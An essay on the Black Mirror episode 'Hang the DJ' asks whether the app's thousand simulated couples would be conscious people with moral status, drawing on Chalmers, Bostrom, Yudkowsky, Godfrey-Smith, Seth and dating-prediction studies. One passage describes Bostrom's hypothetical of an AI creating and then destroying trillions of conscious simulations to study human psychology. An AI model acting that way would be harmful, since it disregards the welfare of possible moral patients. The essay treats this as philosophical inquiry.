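# "Hang the DJ" and the Moral Status of Simulated People

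## What happens in "Hang the DJ" and how it has been read

"Hang the DJ" is an episode of *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's British anthology series about technology. Brooker wrote the episode, Tim Van Patten directed it, and Netflix released it on 29 December 2017. For most of its 51 minutes it is a romantic comedy about Frank and Amy, who live under a system that decides whom they date and for how long. In the last few minutes viewers learn that this Frank and Amy are simulations. A dating app is running a thousand simulated pairs to test whether the real Frank and Amy, who have never met, would suit each other. The simulations end once the app has a result.

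That is good news for the two people in the real world, but whether anyone should mind on behalf of the simulated ones depends on what they are. A moral patient is a being whose interests count in their own right when others decide how to act. A dog is usually thought to be one, but a car is not, even though smashing it may wrong its owner. Moral status is the standing that a moral patient has. In *Reality+*, a book about virtual worlds, the philosopher David Chalmers (2022) ascribes it to any being "whose welfare we need to take into account in our moral deliberations". Consciousness means having experiences of any kind, and sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A simulated Amy who saw a stone skip across a lake, but never felt delight, boredom or any other good or bad feeling about anything, would be conscious without being sentient. If she had no experiences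 at all, she would be neither, even if she laughed convincingly at Frank's jokes.

### The plot

The simulated copies of Frank and Amy live in something like an expensive holiday village with a wall around it. A regime that the inhabitants call the System assigns each of them one partner after another. Every relationship has an expiry date, which the couple can look up together on Coach, a talking disc that everyone carries. Coach explains that the System learns from each relationship and will name a partner for life on "pairing day", with a success rate of 99.8%. People who refuse to comply risk banishment.

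Frank and Amy get twelve hours together, like each other, and part. The System then pairs Frank for a year with Nicola, who dislikes him on sight. Amy gets nine months with Lenny, whose loud exhaling she finds harder and harder to bear, and then a string of partners for 36 hours each. She sleeps with all of them and begins to feel detached from what her body is doing.

When the System matches the two again, they agree not to look up the expiry date, but Frank looks anyway. The display shows five years, then recalculates down to 20 hours because he has broken the agreement. The next day Amy notices that every stone she skips bounces exactly four times. Frank confesses with an hour left, and she is furious.

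More partners follow. On the eve of her pairing day, Amy is allowed to say goodbye to one person, and she picks Frank. She points out that neither of them remembers anything from before the System, and concludes that their world is a test they can pass only by rebelling. A man approaches with a taser. Amy touches it, it stops working, and everyone else in the restaurant freezes. The couple run to the wall and climb it as the world disintegrates around them. They arrive in a dark space among hundreds of other Franks and Amys with numbers over their heads. A tally of 1,000 completed simulations and 998 rebellions appears, and all the Franks and Amys break up into pixels.

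The story then cuts to a crowded bar. The real Frank and Amy, the app's users, are strangers whose phones show they are a 99.8% match. They look at each other across the room while the Smiths' "Panic" plays. The episode takes its title from the song's chorus.

### What the app does, and what viewers never learn

Without the romance, the procedure has five steps:

1. The app copies the users. Each simulation, or run, needs its own Frank and its own Amy, so this one match takes 2,000 copies.
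2. It runs each pair through the System's world, with its assigned partners and expiry dates.
3. It counts the runs in which the two copies rebel in order to stay together.
4. It reports that count to the users as a percentage: 998 out of 1,000 makes 99.8%.
5. It ends the simulated worlds, and the copies with them.

The score measures how often two people will defy an authority for each other, which is different from whether they would be happy together. It is also unrelated to the 99.8% that Coach advertises, which is supposed to be the System's success rate across all users. The critic at TV Obsessive, a television criticism site, finds the real score wildly generous and would be impressed by a couple who rebelled in one run out of a hundred.

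Brooker leaves out most of what a moral assessment would need, including how the app makes the copies. The Amy on screen could be a reconstruction of somebody's brain or an educated guess from somebody's dating profile, which are very different things. TheWrap's *'Hang the DJ' Is 'Black Mirror' at Its Most Beautifully Cynical* remarks that the last scene gives no information about the app's makers or its wider workings, and infers only that the app must hold a great deal of data on both users. The bar scene also doesn't show whether the users know how the app arrived at its number.

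Nicola, Lenny and everyone else inside the wall may be copies of other users or just background figures. TV Obsessive's critic supposes that they are copies, in which case the simulations involve far more than 2,000 people. The Frank on screen lives through a full year with Nicola, however long that takes on the app's computers. If the other runs resemble this one, a single match involves more than 2,000 years of simulated life.

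The episode also leaves unclear what the copies understand at the end. Amy has worked out that she is in a test, but nobody tells her what the test is for, that another Amy exists outside it, or that passing does not affect how long she lasts.

### Brooker's account

Brooker said he got the idea from Spotify, according to HuffPost UK's *'Black Mirror': 'Hang The DJ' Inspired By Spotify, Says Charlie Brooker*. He imagined a service that would give people a playlist of relationships to get through before they settled down. He called it "a bit like Spotify for dates" in The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted by Hypable. This gave him a setting but hardly a plot, since characters whose relationships are all fixed in advance have little to do. The twist that the whole arrangement exists to provoke a rebellion solved this problem, because the story could then separate Frank and Amy and let them fight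 their way back to each other.

The idea of running the simulation a thousand times came from an earlier conversation about "White Christmas", a 2014 *Black Mirror* special in which interrogators extract a confession from a simulated copy of a suspect. Someone asked Brooker whether a court could admit that confession as evidence. In the 2018 companion book *Inside Black Mirror*, he recalls replying that one could make the result more reliable by repeating the simulation with a slightly different setting each time. This is statistically sound, because a thousand confessions are less likely to be a fluke than one. But if a simulated copy is a person, it also means interrogating a thousand people.

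Brooker discussed the couples who do not rebel in a January 2018 interview with Entertainment Weekly that Twinfinite's *Black Mirror 'Hang The DJ'* quotes at length. He says "a lot of torturous conversations about what's really going on" led to the decision that a cloud-based service was simulating the couple 1,000 times. He supposes that the people in the two obedient pairs would each go to some random partner and then their world would stop. "The system has served its purpose and your reality ends," he says, using "the system" to mean the app. He introduces this with "I would think", so it is closer to a writer's guess about his own story than to a fact within it. It also makes the ending sound like something that happens only to the obedient, although the rebels on screen dissolve too, after they get over the wall.

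The makers don't seem to have found any of this grim. The producer Nick Pitt described the visual effect of the dissolving figures as a "graceful leaving of their body". Brooker called the scene in the bar "a very happy moment", and the executive producer Annabel Jones, in an interview with Awards Daily, cited the episode as proof that *Black Mirror* is often not bleak.

### The critics

Many reviewers took the ending that way. Chakelian (2018), in the New Statesman piece *Charlie Brooker thinks he hates Tinder*, reads the episode as a vindication of dating apps by a man who complains about them in interviews. Twinfinite's explainer praises accurate results "without the cost of the user" and does not discuss whether the copies are harmed. GamesRadar+'s *Prison or Utopia?* calls what viewers have been watching "nothing but algorithmic code". If that is right, there is nobody to worry about,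 but the phrase assumes that the code does not amount to a person. Even TheWrap's critic, who finds the ending deeply cynical, is thinking of the users. They enjoy a story of defiance that turns out to be a feature of the product, much as rebels buy mass-produced jeans that are marketed to them.

A few critics did notice the copies. Zack Handlen, in The A.V. Club's *Big Brother is love on a satisfying Black Mirror*, gave the episode an A− and called it the sweetest of the season. His one complaint is that the ending is too neat. He wants to know how aware the simulated Frank and Amy were and what they felt when they found out what they were for, and he notes that other episodes that season are concerned with the rights of digital duplicates while this one is not. He suggests that the copies may be programmed to enjoy themselves, then asks, "And does that make it okay?" Frank's year with Nicola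 and Amy's numbness after Lenny give that suggestion little support. In the next paragraph, Handlen wonders whether he is working too hard to find fault, and he concludes that the plan behind the story is kind.

Kathryn VanArendonk's (2018) Vulture essay, *Let's Talk About the Ending of Black Mirror's 'Hang the DJ'*, is blunter about what happens. She writes that the copies are "built to be sacrifices" and "martyrs for a cause they did not choose". She enjoys the undertone of sadness this gives the happy ending, but the theme bothers her. The Frank and Amy who choose freely are destroyed so that the other Frank and Amy can leave the choice to an algorithm, and the audience has to cheer for the second couple. She also says in a single sentence that the copies "weren't real" and that the app created and destroyed "their whole personhood". Both can hardly be true, because if there was personhood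 to destroy, something real was lost, whatever it was made of.

The most direct treatment is in TV Obsessive, whose critic asks whether it would be ethical to pass the miseries of dating on to digital copies. The critic first considers a defence, that people who date already suffer, so an app that moves the suffering to copies adds none to the world. But the app turns one user's bad year into a thousand copies' bad years, and it must also run simulations for all the couples who turn out not to match. Those copies go through the System's relationships with no Frank or Amy to make it worthwhile. The critic therefore asks whether the arrangement still looks defensible if we take out the love story and multiply what remains. The answer depends on whether dating is worth it for people who never find "the one". The critic doesn't settle this, but does ask whether the app only works for people who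 don't care about the copies' moral status. This argument goes further than either of the better-known reviews, though it still assumes that the copies can suffer.

### The copies in other episodes

In other *Black Mirror* episodes, viewers can usually tell whose side to take. The copies in "White Christmas" endure long stretches of simulated time so that their owners can extract confessions or household service from them, and the blog post *upload lives matter or else* cites the episode as a picture of slavery and torture. In "USS Callister", released on the same day as "Hang the DJ", the programmer Robert Daly fills a private video game with digital versions of his colleagues and torments them there. In "Black Museum", from the same season, a showman sells visitors the chance to electrocute the copy of an executed prisoner. In the 2025 sequel "USS Callister: Into Infinity", the copies are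 illegal, and, as Tallerico notes in a review for RogerEbert.com, the head of the games company tries to cover up their existence.

All of these have a villain, or at least somebody who decides to use a copy. "Hang the DJ" has no such character, only a dating app and two nice people in a bar. TV Obsessive's critic places its treatment of copies somewhere between the torture in "USS Callister" and the respect in "San Junipero", the 2016 episode in which two women choose a simulated afterlife together.

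The copies in the two episodes also see themselves differently. Gaming Nexus' *The digital philosophy of Black Mirror and the USS Callister* groups the two 2017 episodes as stories of copies who feel they are still the people they always were, only trapped. That description fits Daly's crew, who remember their jobs and families, better than it fits Frank and Amy, who have no earlier life to remember and nothing outside to miss.

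### Who cites the episode

Philosophers and other researchers seem to have made little use of "Hang the DJ" as a case about simulated people. The most prominent mention is a single sentence, which does not name the episode, in Chalmers's introduction to *Reality+*. After describing simulated people who have simulated brains and bodies and who are born, grow old and die, Chalmers says that some simulated worlds will exist for research or prediction. His first example is a dating app, "as seen on the TV series Black Mirror", that simulates many futures for a couple to see whether they are compatible. The next is a historian who wants to know what would have happened if Hitler had not gone to war with the Soviet Union. Chalmers uses these examples to show why anyone would build such a world, and in that passage he does not ask what the builders would owe the couple.

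In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, the economist Annie Liang (2025) cites the episode in a footnote as a fictional forerunner of dating platforms that let AI imitations of their users talk to each other. She examines whether such matching works, modeling a personality as a point in a space with many dimensions and a clone as the same point shifted by random error. With enough dimensions, meeting just two people in person gives a better expected match than searching any number of clones. She does not cite the episode to discuss what anyone might owe a clone.

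Yazdizadeh's journal article *Love as a Risk-Averse Event* (2025) is about romance and the avoidance of risk in "Hang the DJ". Interactive Intelligence comes closer to the question of moral status in *A Troubled Reality* (2020), a blog post that came out of a group viewing, which says that "the simulated is more real than we give it credit for". Backman-Daniels used science fiction to think about the moral consideration of artificial minds, but the *Black Mirror* episodes she chose were "White Christmas" and "Be Right Back", in which a bereaved woman orders an imitation of her dead boyfriend.

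The philosophical idea that best fits the app is "mind crime," a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014, before the episode came out, for moral harm that takes place inside a computation. Arbital's online reference entry *Mindcrime* describes one way this could happen, in which a predictive model of a human being is so detailed that the model is itself a person.

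## Whether the app could predict a match without creating people

Bostrom's example of mind crime in *Superintelligence* (2014) resembles the app. An AI trying to understand human psychology might create trillions of conscious simulated people, put them in simulated surroundings and study their reactions. Once it had learned what it could, it might destroy them, much as scientists kill lab rats at the end of an experiment.

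Arbital's "problem of sapient models" is that people trying to predict human behaviour accurately could create a person by accident. The app's makers want to know how the real Frank and Amy would treat each other, so they keep whichever model gets this right most often. How Amy treats Frank when they meet again depends on what she remembers of him, how worn down she is by Lenny and what Frank has just said. A model that leaves any of this out will sometimes get her wrong, so the makers end up with more and more detailed models as they look for accuracy. If a detailed enough model of a person is itself a person, then at some point the makers have created one. The model could lack the real Amy's past and still be a person, because it need not be the same person as her.

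In Arbital's version of the problem, a powerful AI might create people unintentionally while working out what the author of a toaster oven's instructions meant. The app's makers don't have that excuse, because their product works by running simulated copies of Frank and Amy.

The weakest step is the claim that leaving out details makes a prediction less accurate. An insurer can predict how many drivers will crash next year without modelling any driver's mind. Arbital concedes that an efficient system might calculate with a range of possible Amys and never represent one in full. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already replied in *Nonperson Predicates*, a 2008 post, that this would be convenient but nobody knows it to be true. The abstract parts of a model still interact, and the whole might be sentient anyway. Whether a match can be predicted with little computation is partly an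 empirical question.

### Predicting attraction from questionnaires

Dating companies have long tried to predict matches with questionnaires. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested the idea on two groups of students, of 163 and 187. The students answered a half-hour questionnaire and, a week or two later, each went on about a dozen four-minute dates. The questionnaires produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second, including personality, values and what each student wanted in a partner. After every date, both students rated how much they desired the other.

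The researchers split these ratings into three parts: how much the rater desired people in general, how much people in general desired the person rated, and how much the rater desired that person in particular. The third part, pair-specific desire, was the largest, and it is what matching services claim to sell. A machine-learning method called random forests, which can detect complicated combinations of traits, explained 4–18% of the variation in the first part and 7–27% in the second. For pair-specific desire, the range was about −4.6% to 1.3%. A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair.

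The method did explain 16–29% of pair-specific desire when it used what students reported straight after each date, such as whether they had felt chemistry. This is a weak reason to simulate the date, because feeling chemistry with somebody is hardly separate from desiring them. Eastwick and Joel (2025), in *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, raise a similar worry about research on established couples, whose answers about things such as trust and commitment may mostly express one overall feeling. They cite a deliberately nonsensical questionnaire with items such as "The daffodil in my relationship is close to ideal". People who scored high on it were also more satisfied with their relationships.

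Later studies haven't found a formula for predicting matches. *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2022) followed 208 single people for seven months as they reported on 1,065 potential partners, and found only modest support for the idea that certain kinds of people are attracted to certain kinds of partners. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (2020) pooled data on 11,196 established couples. People's judgments of their own relationship explained about 45% of the variation in their current satisfaction, but no combination of self-reports predicted much about whether a relationship would get better or worse.

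None of this shows that the app has to create people to predict a match. Researchers may have asked the wrong questions, or used too few participants to detect many tiny effects. Attraction may also depend on small accidents, as in an earthquake, a comparison Joel and colleagues make. In that case even perfect copies would be attracted to each other in some runs and not in others, and the app could report only the odds.

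In the episode, 998 of 1,000 runs end the same way, so the differences between runs rarely change the result. This makes it more plausible that the app could predict a match with less computation, although the result could still depend on fine details that every copy of Amy shares.

### Predicting people with language models

A language model can imitate a particular person without a copy of their brain. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. In the 2024 version, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on American attitudes, 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks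 later.

The 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Given the interview and other survey answers, the model picks the person's actual answer 72.8% of the time, against 60.4% with only demographic facts such as age and gender. People repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the model's accuracy is now about 92% of theirs. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers reaches 75.2%.

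*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. The researchers built simulations of people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the people and their simulations new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.20. The simulations' answers were also no closer to the people's answers than those of simulations built only from demographic information.

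Park and colleagues see the same failure when their model has only demographics, since it then resembles a generic respondent more than the person it simulates. With the interview and survey answers, the simulation agrees with the person 73% of the time and with the generic respondent 64% of the time. A strong model with rich material can evidently capture something individual, at least about opinions.

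However, opinions are relatively easy to predict because people's views on religion or the courts are fairly stable and often come out in an interview. The transcripts contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and evidence for inferring it in about four in ten. It is harder to predict whether Amy will forgive Frank for looking at the expiry date, because that depends on what he says next and how she takes it.

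The closest thing to this in Park and colleagues' study is a set of economic games for real money, in which people choose whether to trust or cooperate with someone else. The interviews and surveys did not help predict those choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with all the material, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 from guessing the average choice every time.

Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, built something much closer to the app. They started from records of 8,378 real speed dates. One language model turned each participant's profile into a character sketch of 300–500 words, and another played both characters on a date, giving each thoughts that the other could not see. A model acting as an observer then rated the couple.

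The researchers present this as an improvement on older methods, but it did practically no better when it used information from before the dates. One of their measures is the probability that a pair who matched gets a higher score than a pair who did not, which would be 0.50 by chance. The simulated dates reached 0.60, and an ordinary statistical formula using the same profiles reached 0.61. The sketches had little detail and the models were small, so better ones might predict better.

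Shang and colleagues also prove that their predicted matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people's behaviour approaches that of the real people. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide a relationship and that people act consistently in them. The theorem gives a reason to make the simulated behaviour more accurate, but it puts no condition on what happens inside the model to produce that behaviour.

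So far, simulations that don't copy people's brains have predicted opinions fairly well but compatibility between two people poorly. This is some evidence that predicting individuals doesn't require brain emulation, but very little evidence about what predicting a relationship would require. These results also leave open whether a language model playing Amy would itself be a person.

### A test for programs that are not people

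The app's makers might want to check whether a model is a person before they run it. Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that takes a program and returns 0 or 1. It must return 1 for every person, including a simulated one like Amy, but may return either result for anything else, such as a spreadsheet. A 0 therefore means that the program is certainly not a person, while a 1 leaves the question open. Such a test is meant to be easier to devise than an explanation of consciousness, because it only has to identify some of the programs that are not people.

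A test that flags every program would satisfy the definition but be useless. A useful test has to clear some programs that predict human behaviour well, and Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't have one. Clearing a program requires knowing of a feature that every person needs and the program lacks. Approving whole categories is risky too. Arbital points out that even a simulation of gravity could in principle contain a person, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer that runs one.

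Choosing the most accurate model makes the makers more likely to select a person by mistake. Suppose the most accurate models of Amy are people and the test recognises nearly all of them. The most accurate model that the test classes as not a person is then quite likely to be one of the people it missed. The makers also can't safely check by running a model and asking whether it is conscious, because running it may create a person.

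In the comments on Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky debates this with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano thinks that a system with even a basic grasp of human views could avoid the worst cases and ask people about the doubtful ones. He adds that the reason for running a program is a clue, and calls wanting to predict what a person will do a "tipoff". Yudkowsky doubts that a system could learn enough about people to judge such cases without simulating some along the way.

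Christiano's approach looks more promising for the app than for an AI with many hidden models of other minds. The app's makers have one product, which they designed to behave like two particular human beings for years. They don't need a general theory of persons to see that it is a doubtful case.

### How much of a world the app needs

Another way to create fewer people is to simulate less of the world around Frank and Amy. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) considers how small a simulated world could be if we lived in one. He imagines a single city with a false screen at its edge. News from elsewhere is fake, and anyone who leaves stops existing until they come back with false memories of a trip. He thinks this might well take fewer resources than simulating a planet. If the inhabitants noticed a mistake, the simulators could fix it and rewrite their memories.

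Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that something has to generate even false memories. If he remembers a long Zoom call with Schwitzgebel, who was supposedly in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. Chalmers thinks this would take something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. Other New Yorkers also have friends elsewhere, and those friends have friends, so a simulation of one city would soon have to include billions of people.

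Brooker's walled village avoids this extra computation because the copies remember nothing from before the System and have nobody outside to call. Chalmers finds simulated creatures with few memories "somewhat odd" because he can't see why anyone would bother to make them, but predicting a match is a reason to make them. The copies also form new memories, such as those of a year with Nicola or nine months with Lenny.

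However, leaving out the past may make the prediction less accurate. The real Amy's family and ex-boyfriends have shaped her, so a copy without their influence is a poor guide to her. The app might remove her memories but keep their effects on her character, as some people with amnesia keep their habits. If the app scans her brain, it can copy those effects without simulating her past, because the real Amy has already lived it. If it has only her dating profile, it has to invent them, which again raises Chalmers's question about where they come from.

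The app could also simulate less time. Shang and colleagues consider it impossible to simulate years of a relationship, so in a second experiment they put simulated married couples through a few critical events, such as a job offer 2,000 miles away. This method did somewhat worse at telling divorced couples from married ones than a formula applied to the couples' questionnaires. Still, an app that worked this way could avoid simulating most of Frank's year with Nicola.

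Nicola and Lenny might not need full minds. Schwitzgebel mentions small simulations in which most apparent people are "mock-up sprites" with no experiences. Chalmers thinks a low-grade model of someone would be easy to detect, and Amy lives with Lenny for nine months, which gives her plenty of time to notice. But unless Lenny is also a copy of a user, he only has to convince Amy, and the app does not have to reproduce a real person's behaviour.

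A language model might be able to predict a match without creating people. Chalmers replies that such a system would be a high-grade simulation of behaviour instead of a brain, and that it is "far from clear" whether anything could behave so convincingly without being conscious. If nothing could, Lenny would be conscious too, and the app's makers would have to consider him as well. The 36-hour partners could be simulated in much less detail, and the diners who freeze in the restaurant could be little more than moving pictures.

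### What the last 900 runs add

The number of runs is easier to assess. If the runs are independent and each has the same unknown chance of ending in rebellion, a 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to turn a count of rebellions into a range of plausible values for that chance.

| Runs | Rebellions | Copies of Frank and Amy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | about 72% to 100% |
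| 100 | 100 | 200 | about 96.3% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 998 | 2,000 | about 99.3% to 99.9% |

Ten runs leave a lot of doubt, but 100 remove most of it. The last 900 runs raise the lower bound by about three percentage points and create 1,800 more copies. If the true chance of rebellion is 99.8%, the first 100 runs will all end in rebellion about four times in five. It is hard to imagine a user who would cross the bar for a 99.3% match but not for a 96.3% one. If a lower bound of 90% were enough, 35 runs (70 copies) would suffice, provided they all ended in rebellion.

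Extra runs also can't correct a mistake that all the copies share. If the app has got Amy slightly wrong, a thousand runs give a precise estimate of how someone slightly different from her would behave. To fix this, the app would have to copy her more accurately, and if the sapient-models argument is right, more accurate copies are more likely to be people.

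## Whether the copies would be conscious and have moral status

The most faithful copy of Amy would be a brain emulation, which reproduces the workings of her particular brain instead of only predicting what she does. In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the brain itself, and that simulated people would therefore matter as much as anyone else. His argument relies on functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of. On the opposing biological view, consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that a computer simulation lacks.

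### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends functionalism with a thought experiment meant to show that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the others and on signals from outside. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the whole system would behave. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

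Suppose a silicon duplicate of Amy's brain would have no experiences. Now imagine replacing one neuron in her real brain with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones, then replacing the neuron next to it and connecting the two chips directly, and so on until only chips are left. At every step, the parts interact as they did before, so Amy behaves as she did before.

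Her brain was conscious at the start and, by assumption, is not at the end, so her experience must have disappeared during the process. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron ended it, and somebody could switch her experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, because no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.

If her experience faded instead, then halfway through, Amy would say that the lake is bright blue and Lenny's breathing is unbearable, while experiencing a murky grey and a faint murmur. She would be perfectly rational, yet wrong about almost everything she was experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is implausible as well. The remaining possibility is that her experience never faded, in which case the silicon duplicate is conscious.

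He uses a similar argument to show that the duplicate's experiences would be of the same kind. If replacing neurons with chips turned red experiences into blue ones, an apple would look noticeably different at two stages of the replacement that were no more than a tenth of the brain apart. If a chip version of that tenth were installed in someone's head as a spare circuit, with a switch, the apple would flip between red and blue for them, and they would notice nothing even while paying full attention.

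John Searle, a philosopher who took the biological view of consciousness, imagined a patient who notices that she is going blind as her neurons are replaced. She wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could correspond to this panic, since her remaining neurons behave just as they would have without the replacement.

Another philosopher, Ned Block, objects that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, then experience would change as the tissue was replaced, and people don't always notice when their experience changes. They do miss some changes, but missing one in the background of a scene is very different from failing to notice that you are losing your sight. Chalmers says his argument shows that denying functionalism has bigger drawbacks than people might expect,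 but he doesn't call it a proof.

A head full of chips also differs from a program on a server. Chalmers addresses this by imagining that tiny people take over the neurons' jobs. Each person gradually takes on more of these jobs, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one person does them all. This is roughly how a processor runs a simulated brain. He thinks the experience survives the change if the pattern of cause and effect does.

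### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People FAQ*, uses the replacement argument to support the claim that detailed simulations of people would be conscious and should have human rights. He also imagines talking with a digital copy of himself. The copy would insist that it was conscious, even after he showed it the computer it was running on, just as he would in its place. If a reasoning process like his own reaches this conclusion from the same facts, he asks, "what rational basis could I have for thinking this is wrong?"

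A copy's claim to be conscious can't settle whether it is, since it would make that claim either way. Karnofsky says that if digital people turned out not to be conscious, they would still believe they were, because they would be simulations of people who believe it.

His better argument is that whatever consciousness is, it leads people to say that they are conscious, and the material of their brains plays no part in this. A copy that says so because of the same process has as much reason to believe it as he does. But this argument doesn't help us judge a language model playing Amy, which might say that it is conscious because it learned from the writing of people who say so.

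### What a living brain does

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, defends the biological view, claiming that a computer does not do the same things as a brain, however it is programmed. He does not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious. For this reason, the essay *Digital people*, a reply to Karnofsky, classes his position as a fine-grained kind of functionalism.

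He distinguishes two kinds of activity in the brain. Neurons fire and make other neurons more or less likely to fire, and this network of effects is fairly easy to reproduce on a computer. The brain also has slower electrical rhythms that span large areas, as charged particles flow back and forth across cell membranes. The rhythms and the firing affect each other. In an earlier talk, *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he describes how a neuron may act as part of different groups depending on when it fires, and how the rhythms help to determine which group.

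Some evidence connects these rhythms to consciousness. They change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in humans, flies, bees and octopuses. Martyna Grabowska and her collaborators could tell from a fly's rhythms which object it was attending to. When they used a reward circuit in its brain to draw its attention to a duller object, the rhythms changed. In humans, using a device on the scalp to bring a slow rhythm into closer synchrony has improved performance on memory tasks.

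None of this shows that the rhythms produce experience. Many neuroscientists think they are by-products, and simple versions occur in jellyfish-like animals that are probably not conscious. Godfrey-Smith admits that this part of neuroscience is highly controversial. But if consciousness does depend on the rhythms, a simulated Amy may not be conscious, because a program can calculate the rhythms without the computer having them. Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine would need a different kind of hardware, with something like cell membranes, to have real ones.

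Godfrey-Smith also objects to the word "perfect". In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks readers to suppose that a computer perfectly simulates every neuron and every interaction. Godfrey-Smith asks how exact the timing would have to be, and answers that similarity is only a matter of degree. Replacing neurons would slightly change how the brain works and then how it behaves, perhaps by a millisecond here or there, and the changes would add up. If Amy's behaviour doesn't stay the same, there is less reason to think that her experience does.

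The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives more examples of what a chip would have to do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he explains that silicon replacements would have to detect nitric oxide in an impractically large number of places, because it carries signals between neurons by diffusing freely through their membranes. Some neurons also seem to fire to protect themselves from their own metabolic waste. In a 2026 essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concludes that the replacement argument fails at the first step, because only another neuron could replace a neuron.

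Chalmers answered an objection of this kind in 1995. He argued that if no chip can do a neuron's job, nobody can build a silicon system with the same organisation as a brain, but his principle about systems with the same organisation is still true. Mogensen likewise notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation. In such a world, though, we could not use the principle to decide whether the app's copies are conscious.

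### Whether a simulation has the real thing

Seth objects more broadly that simulating something does not usually create it. A simulated rainstorm, for example, makes nothing wet. He allows an exception for things that are themselves computations, so a simulated brain would be conscious if consciousness were a computation. But he says defenders of brain emulation have assumed from the start that consciousness is a computation.

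He also points out that a computation depends only on the order of its steps, so it would be the same computation even if a million years passed between them. A living brain is different because it must constantly work against decay. If that difference matters for consciousness, the copies might not experience their year with a bad match, even if they complained about it convincingly.

Chalmers's 2024 reply to Godfrey-Smith addresses both the demand for perfection and the rhythms. Brains are noisy, so any neuron might have fired slightly later than it did, and the person would still have behaved like a person. A simulation needs no more precision than this noise allows. It also does not have to match an existing human exactly, so a copy too inaccurate to predict the real Amy's love life could still be conscious.

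Chalmers says that a running simulation does more than describe the rhythms, because the parts of the computer really do affect one another and can do so in a real pattern of oscillation. The simulation lacks the charged particles and the membranes, and he and Godfrey-Smith disagree about whether these matter. Chalmers thinks that consciousness depends on the pattern, which a computer can have, while Godfrey-Smith thinks that it probably depends on physical details below the level at which the brain and the computer match.

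A simulated storm is dry, but a game of chess on a computer is a real game of chess, so whether the copies would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like the storm or the chess game. Chalmers suspects that neurons could be replaced with artificial ones and says that this may even happen in the coming decades, which would provide some evidence. If patients with many artificial neurons behaved normally, Godfrey-Smith's prediction about behaviour would look wrong. Block could still say that the patients' experience had changed without their noticing.

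Defenders of the biological view also disagree about which parts of biology matter. Seth connects consciousness with the predictions a brain makes to keep its body alive. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, rejects an ambitious version of this idea, which holds that animals act to avoid surprises. For example, a male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises for decades by staying in his den, but he has to leave it to mate.

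In a 2026 post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel sorts biological views into two kinds and finds neither entirely compelling. Seth says that his own view is a minority position and that nobody has a conclusive argument for it. Chalmers accepts that biological views are serious possibilities. In his rejoinder to Chalmers, *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), Godfrey-Smith gives a 10% probability to the view that simulations could have roughly humanlike experience. That probability is low, but too high to ignore when there are thousands of copies.

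### From consciousness to moral status

Chalmers thinks the copies have moral status if they are conscious. He argues for this with a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver diverts it towards five "zombies", who are almost exactly like people but have no experiences. Most people he has polled would kill the zombies. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, people are less sure, and Chalmers says his own intuition wavers. He nevertheless holds that a being with no capacity for consciousness has no moral status, and that any being with this capacity has at least a little.

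Peter Singer, whose 1975 book *Animal Liberation* inspired the modern animal rights movement, sets a stricter condition than consciousness. He thinks a being has moral status only if it is sentient, meaning that it can suffer or enjoy things. This view goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham in the 18th century.

Chalmers replies by imagining "philosophical Vulcans", extreme versions of Mr Spock from *Star Trek* who see, think and pursue scientific or moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any other good or bad feeling. He says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. A critic could answer that these Vulcans want to go on living, so killing them might be wrong because it frustrates that desire. Chalmers therefore considers a Vulcan who doesn't care whether it lives or dies, and says that killing it would be monstrous too. He offers little further argument for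 readers who don't share this reaction.

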